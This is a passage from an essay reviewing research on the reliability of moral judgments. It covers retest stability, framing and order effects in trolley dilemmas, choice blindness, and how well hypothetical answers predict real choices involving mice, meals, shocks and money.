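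Averaging is the obvious choice if Ruth's view is steady and her answers scatter around it, since the errors partly cancel. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference for A, which is worth learning from. Averaging works less well if Ruth has replaced one rule with another, because it gives some weight to features she has stopped caring about and might produce a rule she never accepted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that anyone who combines a person's past, present and future preferences has to decide how much each should count, with no obvious way to do so.

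Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that sometimes neither answer should be followed, because some responses express no preference at all. In a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight. Few people are probably that indifferent to who gets a kidney, and hard choices between patients better fit what Ghafouri and colleagues call constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from considerations they do care about. Discarding inconsistent people's answers can also change the results. In another dataset, the less consistent raters judged requests to a chatbot about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

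For kidney choices, averaging a person's answers over a week or two seems the best default, because rules drifted little in that time and much of the instability looks like near-ties or noise. If someone's answers move steadily in one direction, it would be better to ask them why. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting reasons as well as choices, and suggest showing people where they have contradicted themselves. Reasons would help but are an imperfect guide. When participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, those with the most stable answers tended to credit more features than their choices reflected.

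## Dilemmas reworded and reordered, and answers secretly reversed

Unlike the retest studies, which repeated the same question, some experiments have changed the question but kept the facts the same. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* describes a 1993 experiment in which everyone read about the same runaway trolley and the same switch. Half read that throwing the switch would "result in the death of the one innocent person on the side track" and that doing nothing would result in five deaths. The other half read that throwing it would result in five people being saved and that doing nothing would result in one being saved.

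The two versions have identical outcomes, but the wording had a large effect on the answers in both of the study's samples, of 361 and 60 people. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes a similar result from 1996, in which people agreed more readily with diverting the trolley if the question mentioned saving the five than if it mentioned killing the one.

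These are framing effects, and they make it hard to label Ruth. If her answer expresses how she weighs five lives against the rule against killing, it should be the same in both versions. But if she approves of the switch when she reads "saved" and disapproves when she reads "death", a quiz that uses only one version will present one of her two answers as her moral outlook.

Psychologists often express the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral choices in positive or negative terms. When separate groups saw the two descriptions, the average d was 0.50. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect. If opinion on an action is about evenly divided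 and answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 means roughly 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other, while a d of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%.

Some studies find no framing effect. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports that 1,040 people made much the same choices in the classic trolley dilemma under two framings. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, confirmed that any difference was very small. If half the participants saw each version, a study of this size would detect a difference of nine percentage points about four times in five. The result therefore doesn't refute the pooled average, which covers many kinds of scenario, but it suggests that the large effect from 1993 is a poor guide to how much wording changes answers to the trolley dilemma.

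Changes in the question are harder to interpret. Psychologists ask whether an act is right, appropriate or permissible, often as if these were synonyms. *It's not right but it's permitted* compared seven such terms in a study of 660 participants and found subtle differences. Ruth could consistently think that throwing the switch is permissible but not right, so different answers to the two questions need not be a framing effect.

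### Which dilemmas depend on the order

Order effects follow a clearer pattern. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed that in earlier experiments, judgments of a dilemma changed only if most people accepted the sacrifice in it and it came straight after a dilemma in which most people rejected the sacrifice. In one of these experiments, 94% of people found throwing the switch acceptable when that case came first, but only 78% did after reading Footbridge. Approval of pushing the man in Footbridge was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

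To test the pattern, they asked 50 people in Göttingen about five trolley cases. In each, an employee called Karl could save three workers, but doing so would kill a stranger. The cases ranged in small steps from pushing the stranger off a bridge to pressing a switch, with cases in between such as dropping the stranger through a trapdoor. Half the participants started with the push and half with the switch. They rated from 1 to 6 whether Karl should act, and 100 other students each rated only one case.

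| Case | Rated alone | Sequence starting with the switch | Sequence starting with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trapdoor | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

The rating for the push was the same in both orders. The rating for the switch fell by 1.4 points (d ≈ 0.95) when it came later, and the share of people opposed to pressing it rose from 32% to 68%. With 25 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 10 to 60 percentage points. Chance evidently had some influence, because 15% of the students who rated the switch alone opposed pressing it, compared with 32% of those who rated it first in the sequence, even though it was the first question for both groups.

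The individual answers show how the asymmetry arose. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push, 17 later opposed pressing the switch too. Of the 17 who began by accepting the switch, 11 rejected the push at the end. Schwitzgebel (2012) found the same pattern in his own data. His explanation is that people who have condemned the push go on to condemn the switch as similarly bad, whereas people who have approved the switch "dig in their heels" when they get to the push.

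Wiegmann and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People may feel that they need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who rejects the push may therefore think of a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also applies to the switch. Pushing a person may also provoke a strong emotion that earlier answers cannot change. Their experiment was not designed to decide between these explanations. In either case, the answer about the switch is a poor measure of a fixed attitude to using it, because the answer depends partly on which principle the person has just had reason to think of.

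### Whether philosophers do better

Philosophers who rely on thought experiments have argued that findings about ordinary people don't apply to them, because they have training and have usually thought about the cases before. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* notes that this argument, known as the expertise defence, is fairly easy to test, and credits Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman with a pioneering attempt.

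Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. They varied the order of trolley cases, of cases contrasting harmful acts with harmful omissions, and of cases in which the same conduct turns out well or badly by luck. Order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree.

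Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested expertise under conditions meant to favor it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other, either pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar or dropping him in front of it through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

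Across both groups, the average rating of the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (d = 0.62), a change from slightly good to slightly bad. Ratings of the trapdoor case changed by 0.5 of a point and ratings of the push by 0.3 (d = 0.18), and people rated both less bad when they came after the switch. Order therefore affects ratings of the push, though much less than ratings of the switch. Smaller studies had suggested that it didn't affect the push at all.

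The order also affected whether people saw any moral difference between the cases. When the switch came first, 24% gave the push and the switch the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first. Philosophers were not affected less than the others to a statistically significant degree, although there was a faint trend in that direction on this measure.

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest and were less likely to rate the two cases the same. Reflection therefore changed their answers, but it did not make them less dependent on order. Familiarity with trolley problems did not reduce the order effects either. The effects were also no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the matter.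 A person's report that their views are settled therefore appears to be weak evidence that their answers will be stable.

The same participants faced a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme is certain to save 200. The other is a gamble, with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first question they saw described the options in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when it described them in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

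People might have a good reason for answering the two descriptions differently. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 will die" as "at least 600", which would make the safe option better in the first description. In support of this, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* mentions a study from outside ethics in which framing effects disappeared once the problems were fully described. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people's answers to a second question of this type moved towards their answers to the first, even though the wording was as open to Mandel's reading as before. They also doubt that people who study framing effects would misread the numbers. Mandel's explanation may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

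The evidence that order affects philosophers' general principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving others. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them last. In the 2015 study, order made no significant difference: 59% endorsed it when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. Schwitzgebel (2015) concludes that philosophers' judgments about cases might not be stable enough to be secure grounds for theory.

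### What two groups cannot show

All these percentages come from comparing groups who saw different versions. The difference between two groups can be much smaller than the share of people who would have answered differently had they seen the other version, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

An experiment by the philosophers Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich, which Demaree-Cotton includes in her review, provides an unintended example. People read about a traveller who could save a group of captives by shooting one of them. The traveller was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. Among people without philosophical training, 19% thought "you" had a duty to shoot and 53% thought Jim did. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. A researcher who combined equal numbers of philosophers and non-philosophers would find 27.5% for "you" and 31% for Jim,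 and might conclude that the wording hardly matters. But the wording must have changed the answers of at least a quarter of the people in each group, with the two groups shifting in opposite directions.

Nobody knows in advance which people will move which way, so it helps to work out the limits. In a study by Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When people read first about a buyer who was a stranger and last about a buyer who was a friend, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse. In the opposite order, 66% did. If everyone who moved went the same way, the order would change the answers of 22% of people. But up to 12% could have moved in the other direction, which would require 34% to have moved in the first, making 46% in all. The general rule, for percentages x and y in the two groups, is:

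smallest share who would change = the difference between x and y

largest share who would change = x + y or 200 − x − y, whichever is lower

The range is widest when opinion is divided. For the Göttingen switch case, where 32% and 68% were opposed, it runs from 36% to 100%.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that comparisons between groups cannot accurately estimate moral framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect by presenting the different versions to the same people. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

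When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated their dilemmas to the same people after a week, 14% of answers switched sides even though the wording was the same. So when a study gives the same people two framings of a dilemma, the count of changed answers mixes the effect of the framing with ordinary noise.

Suppose that 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under another, and that single answers have a retest correlation of .66. If answers follow a bell curve, about 31% of people will change sides between the two wordings. But about 27% of an evenly divided group would change sides after seeing the same wording twice. The total hardly rises because the new wording makes changes in one direction more common and changes in the other less common. Almost 26% of people change in the direction the wording favors and almost 6% in the opposite direction, compared with about 13.5%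 each way when the wording stays the same. To measure the effect of the wording, a researcher therefore needs the direction of the changes, and preferably a comparison group that sees the same version twice.

People who see both versions in one sitting may also notice the similarity and repeat their first answer to be consistent. That would make the framing effect look smaller than it is.

### Whether framing effects discredit moral intuitions

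The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has used these findings to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. On this view, Ruth may be justified in believing that pushing the stranger is wrong without having an argument for it. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that many moral intuitions are unreliable because they depend on framing, and that anyone who knows this needs independent support before trusting one.

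Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support, but says that the size of the effect matters. People are justified in believing what they see even though eyesight is sometimes wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a probability of error that is clearly too high is 45%. Demaree-Cotton reviewed the published experiments and treated the difference between two groups as the chance that a random participant would have answered differently under the other frame. The statistically significant effects averaged 20%, so she concluded that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She leaves open whether that is reliable enough, but thinks it is enough to give a belief some initial justification.

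Her 80% is too high as an estimate of how many answers would stay the same, because it assumes that all changes go in one direction. The 20% is therefore a minimum. In the worked example with a 20-point difference between the wordings, 31% of answers changed. Most of those changes were noise, and she could fairly say that framing did not cause them. But an intuition is no more trustworthy if it would change from one day to the next than if it would change with the wording.

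The average also depends heavily on one study. Of the 30 significant effects in her table, 15 come from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study and average 13 points, while the other 15 average 27 points. It is hard to say which average is closer to the truth, because the other studies were mostly small, and in a small study only a large difference is statistically significant.

Demaree-Cotton left out experiments that ask people what to do without asking for a moral judgment, including those based on the disease problem. The omission is defensible, since someone might choose a programme for reasons that have little to do with morality. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman regard the choice as a moral one because other people's lives depend on it. The difference among the philosophers they tested was 47 percentage points, which would leave at most 53% of answers unchanged, slightly below the 55% that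 Sinnott-Armstrong considers clearly inadequate.

However, both sides count a changed answer as a wrong one. When Ruth approves of an act under one wording and disapproves under the other, one of her two answers is right. If 31% of people contradict themselves in this way, the error rate across both wordings is at least half of that, or about 16%. For the disease problem it is at least 24%. The true rates could be higher, since people can also be consistently wrong, but framing experiments alone don't establish an error rate anywhere near 45%.

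Several influences may also act on a judgment at once. If three frames each had an independent one-in-five chance of deciding a judgment, the chance that none did would be .8 × .8 × .8, or 51%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but replies that nobody had yet studied how frames combine. Psychologists have reported that disgusting smells or clean hands also change moral verdicts, but *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* finds enough publication bias in this research to cast doubt on the effect. It finds some bias in research on order effects too, but also what is probably a real effect.

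Her best argument is that researchers choose cases on which people are torn, because nobody expects wording to change the view that torturing a child is wrong. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake. The switch case therefore doesn't show that moral beliefs in general are unreliable. But the argument is less helpful to anyone who wants to label Ruth, because moral quizzes also consist largely of such cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that people demand more reliability where mistakes are more serious, as with an aeroplane compared with a skateboard, and that mistakes about killing are serious.

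### Letting people reconsider

People can correct some of these inconsistencies when given the chance. In the largest experiment reported in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent. At first, people rated the two cases differently in 62% of the pairs. This figure overstates the inconsistency because it includes one-point differences, and the average gap in those pairs was about 1.7 points. It is also not far above the share of ratings that changed when people saw identical dilemmas a week apart.

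Everyone then answered again. One group saw the cases one at a time as before, and a second saw each pair together on one screen. A third saw the pairs together along with their earlier answers, and had to say whether those answers were consistent. Of the pairs that people had rated differently the first time, the first group gave matching ratings to 38%, the second to 52% and the third to 51%.

Some of this improvement would have happened by chance. Pairs that are far apart on one occasion tend to be closer on the next, just as an unusually bad exam result is usually followed by a better one. But the average inconsistency over all the pairs, including those that had matched at first, also fell, from 5.16 to 3.16 on a scale from 0 to 25, which chance alone would not have produced. Individual scores fell by 23% on average when people saw the cases separately and by 38% when they saw them together.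 With the extra prompt they fell by 48%, but the difference between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant.

People who openly recognised that they had been inconsistent were more likely to fix it, but some fixed it without saying so. Others admitted the inconsistency and left it, perhaps because they decided that the cases differed after all. Still others may never have noticed a problem. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 British participants, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people are better at spotting inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*).

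A quiz could use this by showing Ruth both wordings side by side before recording her answer. Her answer would then depend less on the wording, but it might be a view she had only just formed. Even if she answered both wordings the same way, she might answer differently next month.

### A survey that changed people's answers

If people can miss a conflict between two of their own answers, they might also miss an answer that isn't theirs. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 2012) tested this with a survey form whose wording secretly changed after people answered. The survey asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, which were general principles for some people and current controversies for others. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale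 to fight crime and terrorism.

The form sat on a clipboard, with some of the statements printed on a slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of stronger glue pulled off the slip and exposed another copy of the statements, with two reversed in meaning. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted". The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had firmly opposed surveillance now appeared to have firmly supported it. The researcher then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers.

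Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed answers, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one of the two statements. Hall and Johansson had earlier found the same effect with other kinds of choice, such as which of two faces was more attractive, and called it choice blindness.

Inattention is an obvious objection, and it can explain why people did not spot the switch when they turned the page, since they fill in surveys quickly and one changed word is easy to miss. It does not easily explain why they went along with the reversed statement when they had just read it aloud and were talking about it. A better version of the objection is that people noticed something odd and concluded that they had misread the statement the first time. That would be sensible, since few people suspect that a survey has been altered, and their own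 mark on the page is normally good evidence of what they thought.

Some participants may also have defended the reversed answers out of politeness, because it is awkward to tell a researcher that the form is wrong. Many of the statements also have good arguments on both sides. If Ruth thinks that privacy and security both matter, she can argue for either version of the surveillance statement without inventing reasons, as Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers predicts.

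*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. The researchers secretly reversed some of the participants' answers to political questions, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When asked about the same issues later in the session and again a week later, participants had shifted towards the false answers. Politeness would not explain a change that lasts after the conversation is over. The shift was considerably larger among people asked to give arguments for their supposed views than among those who had only confirmed them. People who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the reversals, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

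People may have shifted because their own arguments convinced them, or because they remembered the false answer and tried to be consistent with it. A week's delay is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The issues were also political, so it is uncertain how long the effect would last for a moral principle.

The experiments are much better evidence that people make up their moral reasons on the spot than that they make up their answers. Someone who defends a view they never expressed must be inventing the defence, and it will sound like the defence of a real conviction. Their original answer may still have come from a lasting attitude, perhaps a weak or mixed one. If people improvised every answer, they would repeat their answers to MFQ statements after two and a half years much less often than they do.

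The results complicate the kidney researchers' recommendation to ask people for reasons as well as choices. If Ruth misreads a question or clicks the wrong patient, and then has to justify her answer, she may persuade herself that it was right and give the same answer the following week.

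## Hypothetical answers compared with real choices about harm

A person could answer every version of the trolley problem the same way for ten years and still act differently when faced with a real victim. Researchers can't test this with a real trolley, so they have compared people's answers about imaginary emergencies with their real choices involving electric shocks, meals and small sums of money.

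### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked students to rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate the sacrifice would be in each of ten trolley-type dilemmas. One to two weeks later, the students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. One student withdrew at this point, and 192 chose whether to press the button. No mouse received a shock, and the researchers told each student this straight afterwards.

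Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 34% said they would not, while only 16% of the students who faced real mice let the timer run out without pressing it. As with framing experiments, the difference between the two groups gives only a lower limit on the share of people who would do the opposite of what they imagine doing. Ignoring sampling error, that share could be anywhere from 18% to 50%.

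The students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted the imagined choice but not the real one. For each extra point on the rating scale, the odds of pressing the button were 2.14 times as high in the imagined choice and 1.35 times as high in the real one. The second odds ratio was not significantly different from 1, which would mean no link. If 66% of students with average ratings would press the button in the imagined choice, about 81% of those with ratings a point higher would. In the real choice, the same difference in ratings would raise a starting figure of 84% only to 88%.

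The ratings did predict how students experienced the real choice. Those who had rated sacrifices as more appropriate pressed the button sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, Bostyn therefore says that the dilemmas measure something closely related to real moral thinking.

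Students with stronger psychopathic traits had rated sacrifices as more appropriate (r = .24), as in earlier research, but these traits did not predict who pressed the button. The researchers conclude that students who pressed it, shocking one mouse to spare five, acted out of concern for the greater good and not from a lack of empathy. A null result is weak evidence for this conclusion, especially as only about 30 students refused to press.

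### Disputes over the mouse result

The contrast between 2.14 and 1.35 does not by itself show a gap between hypothetical answers and real choices, because one result can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. When Evans and Brandt (2019) combined the two groups and tested the difference directly, it was not significant (p = .32). The published figures for the real choice give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. Evans and Brandt add that their test had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They also cite a review of 82 studies in which people's hypothetical choices about dividing money predicted how they behaved in real social dilemmas.

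Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept that their data cannot settle whether the two links differ, but they object to treating the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the links are equal. By analogy, a company might test a new cancer drug, find no effect, and then add the results of a few patients who had radiotherapy. The combined data may show a benefit, with no significant difference between the treatments, but this would not show that the drug works.

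The analogy is fair, but it assumes the drug trial was large enough. Bostyn and Roets say their study had a 97% chance of detecting as strong a link with real behaviour as the one they found with the imagined choice, but their own results suggest a much lower figure. An odds ratio of 1.35 with a z-value of 0.83 implies a standard error of about .36 on the logarithmic scale. With a standard error that large, a true odds ratio of 2.14 would reach significance only about 55% of the time.

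The timing also differed between the two groups. The group with real mice chose a week or two after rating the dilemmas, while the group with imagined mice answered just after rating them. Being in the same mood for both tasks, or wanting to stay consistent, could therefore partly explain why the ratings were more strongly linked to the imagined choice than to the real one.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the ratings and found a hint of a link with the real choice. For each dilemma, the students had separately rated how appropriate it would be to make the sacrifice and to refuse it. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, because the mouse experiment forced a choice between the two, and got an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = .077). Bostyn and Roets reply that this treats someone who approves of both options like someone who disapproves of both. Treating them alike seems reasonable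 for predicting a choice between the options, since both people are torn. The evidence is still weak, because the result is marginal and other researchers chose the analysis afterwards.

Plunkett and Greene's other objection matters more for Ruth. They argue that trolley dilemmas were never meant to be "moral personality tests". The dilemmas are useful because most people approve of the switch and disapprove of the push, and that contrast reveals something about how almost everyone thinks. Similarly, a visual illusion helps explain how sight works, but nobody would use one to measure a patient's eyesight. On this view, the mouse experiment doesn't undermine trolley research, but people's answers to the dilemmas aren't a sound basis for labelling them as individuals.

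### Judging an act and doing it

The students had rated whether sacrifices were appropriate, but nobody asked them whether it was right to shock the single mouse. Colman, Gold and Pulford argue in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the study therefore could not show a gap between judgment and behaviour. Ruth might think she ought to press the button but find that she can't. Her judgment would then be stable, and a quiz could report it accurately without predicting what she does.

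In earlier research by the same team, some participants watched a computer animation in which five children in a Ugandan orphanage were about to lose a meal. They could click a switch to make one other child lose a meal instead, and the children really gained or lost meals as a result. Other participants only said what they would do.

| Participants and harm | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
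| British participants, meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, meals | 73% | 49% |
| Students in the mouse study, shocks | 66% | 84% |

People making a real choice were less willing to redirect the loss of a meal than people answering hypothetically said they would be, but more willing to redirect a shock to a mouse. Researchers therefore can't correct hypothetical answers by assuming that real stakes always change people's choices in the same direction.

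In a later experiment with the meals, some participants could save the five only by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, as a stand-in for Footbridge. Fewer people judged this permissible than using the switch, but the proportions who acted did not differ significantly. People who thought an action right were still more likely to perform it, so Colman and colleagues think moral judgments probably predict behaviour to some extent.

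Bostyn and Roets reply that losing a meal is a different kind of harm. The experiment provided the meals, so the children ended up better off whatever participants did, and they felt the effects weeks later on another continent, while the mice were in the room with the participants. These differences could explain why the results went in opposite directions, but the experiments also differed in the victims' species, the type of harm and the participants' nationality, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

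Colman and colleagues instead suggest that the mouse result arose because calm people misjudge how strong feelings will affect them. They cite an experiment in which people gave up less money to spare someone else a mild shock than others said they themselves would. Self-interest is an obvious reason for that gap, because sparing the other person cost money. The students with the mice had nothing to gain from either choice, so their behaviour is harder to explain.

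Colman and colleagues also doubt that the students believed in the shocks, because such deceptions are well known. When the researchers asked the students how sure they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%, though only 12 said they had been completely certain. Allowing for scepticism did not change the results. Bostyn and Roets point out that real shocks would not have made the students less sceptical, since they had to choose before seeing what happened. That is true, but a student who thought the machine was probably harmless was still making a partly hypothetical choice.

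### Two people shocked, or one

Researchers can avoid most of this doubt by giving real shocks to people who have agreed to receive them. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) did so in two studies with 794 participants. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including a trolley case and one about bombing a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later they met three people who were working with the researchers and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. In the close-up version, the participant had to walk over to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

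The researchers wrote in their summary that the hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted the real choices. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Psychologists often describe a correlation of around .30 as moderate. If the quiz classed half the participants as willing to sacrifice, and half of all participants redirected the shock, a correlation of .30 would mean that 65% of the willing group redirected it, compared with 35% of the others. The quiz's classification would then predict a person's choice better than guessing, but would be wrong for about one person in three.

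This does not contradict the mouse study. Its confidence interval, converted to correlations, runs from roughly −.10 to .26, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected among its 192 students.

Neither the distance from the third person nor the sex of the people at risk had a significant effect on what participants did. The result for distance resembles the one for the photograph of the Ugandan child. In hypothetical dilemmas, people object much more to pushing someone than to throwing a switch, but researchers have twice failed to find a clear difference of this kind in what people did. However, pressing a button on someone's shoulder is very different from pushing them off a bridge, and the lack of a significant effect does not prove that distance is irrelevant.

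After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version covering 438 participants, had put the figure at 35%. Most of those who switched did so to spread the pain fairly. One participant said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

### Switching sides to be fair

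Assuming that everybody stayed in the same seat, the four possible pairs of choices led to these results:

| First choice | Second choice | Shocks to the third person | Shocks to each of the pair | Total shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Redirect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirect | Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Anyone who switches their choice in the second round gives all three people exactly one shock. If Ruth believes that people should share an unavoidable burden equally, she has to switch, because after the first round some of them have already been shocked and others haven't. But a quiz that asks only whether she would redirect the harm would count her switch as an inconsistency.

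The effect on a retest correlation can be large. Suppose half the participants redirect the first shock and half don't. A third of each group then switch for the sake of fairness, and everyone else repeats their choice. The correlation between the two choices is only .33, even though nobody has made a mistake or changed their values. A psychologist using the true-score model would attribute two thirds of the variance to measurement error.

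Ordinary dilemmas can't reveal this kind of consistency because they leave out what happened to the people beforehand. Trolley problems, for example, mention no earlier harm to the strangers at risk. To test whether Ruth cares about equal shares, a quiz would have to tell her who had already been harmed and vary this across questions.

Switching from redirecting the shock to doing nothing is better evidence of a concern for fairness than the opposite switch, because it means accepting an extra shock for the sake of equal shares. Someone who did nothing at first and then redirects the second shock reduces the total from four to three, so a utilitarian who regretted the first choice would do the same. The researchers relied on participants' own explanations to tell these motives apart, and the experiments with secretly reversed survey answers give some reason to be cautious about such explanations.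 But a deliberate reversal straight after watching someone suffer looks much more like a concern for fairness than carelessness.

Other explanations participants gave also don't fit the usual labels. Some left the shock with the pair because two people could at least suffer together, while the third person would suffer alone. They were comparing how bad each outcome would be, as a utilitarian would, but a quiz would score their choice as a refusal to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim, so they left the outcome to fate.

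Bostyn writes that participants' first decision "told us nothing" about their second. Two thirds of participants repeated their choice, but the remark could still be literally true, depending on how popular each option was. If participants were evenly divided on each occasion, unrelated choices would differ half the time, so a switching rate of one third would mean that the first choice helped predict the second. But if about 79% redirected the shock on each occasion, or about 79% did nothing on each occasion, unrelated choices would differ 33% of the time (2 × .79 × .21), and the remark would be correct.

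Even if the first choice did not predict the second, it was not necessarily random. The answers people had given two weeks earlier predicted their real choices to some extent, so the first choice must have reflected something that lasted at least that long. It could still fail to predict the second because the first round of shocks had changed the situation and people responded to the change in different ways.

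### Other people's money, four or five years later

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), the harm was financial and the gap between answers and choices was much longer. Dickinson recruited 301 people online who had answered six life-and-death trolley scenarios four to five years before. This time the tracks held bags of money, each worth a $1 bonus to another participant. The trolley would destroy the bags on the main track unless the decision-maker pulled a lever to send it towards the bags on the sidetrack. The scenarios used 15 combinations of zero, one, three or five bags on each track. Dickinson carried out a randomly chosen scenario for a randomly selected group, and the decision-maker's own bonus was safe.

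Dickinson classified people by all their choices. People counted as utilitarians if they always destroyed as few bonuses as possible when the numbers differed. They committed an "immoral omission" if they ever did nothing when the main track held more bags, and an "immoral commission" if they ever pulled the lever when the sidetrack held more. Under a looser definition, pulling the lever when the numbers were equal also counted as an immoral commission.

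| Label in both studies | Increase in probability if the person had earned the same label before | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, all unequal scenarios | 13 points | .003 |
| Utilitarian, only scenarios with bags on both tracks | 7 points | .058 |
| Immoral omission | 18 points | .035 |
| Immoral commission, looser version | 13 points | .072 |
| Immoral commission, strict version | 5 points | not significant |

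A one-tailed test looks for an effect in only one direction, which halves the p-value when the result is in the expected direction. Dickinson had registered in advance the prediction that past immoral choices would predict later ones, so one-tailed tests are legitimate for immoral choices. The usual two-tailed test would double the p-value for omissions to .07, above the conventional limit of .05. The result for utilitarians in all the unequal scenarios would still be significant at about .006, although the registered hypothesis mentioned only immoral choices.

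The finding on omissions is also fragile because only about 14 people committed one, judging by the percentages Dickinson reports for two halves of the sample. Calling these omissions immoral is questionable too, because someone who leaves five bonuses to be destroyed because they refuse to destroy one may be following the deontological principle that makes the trolley problem a dilemma. Dickinson acknowledges that either choice is defensible in the classic case, but still counts refusing to destroy the one bonus as an immoral omission.

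The row for scenarios with bags on both tracks is the most relevant to a standard trolley quiz, because only these scenarios require a sacrifice. The evidence there is weaker because about 87% of participants minimised the losses in all six scenarios, which left little variation to predict, and because the earlier study included very few sacrificial cases.

The stakes were also low. Few people would feel they were violating someone's rights by costing them a dollar, and most choices never took effect. People who would never kill one person to save five might happily destroy one small bonus to save five others, so this task may reveal little about the moral rule that most divides people in Footbridge.

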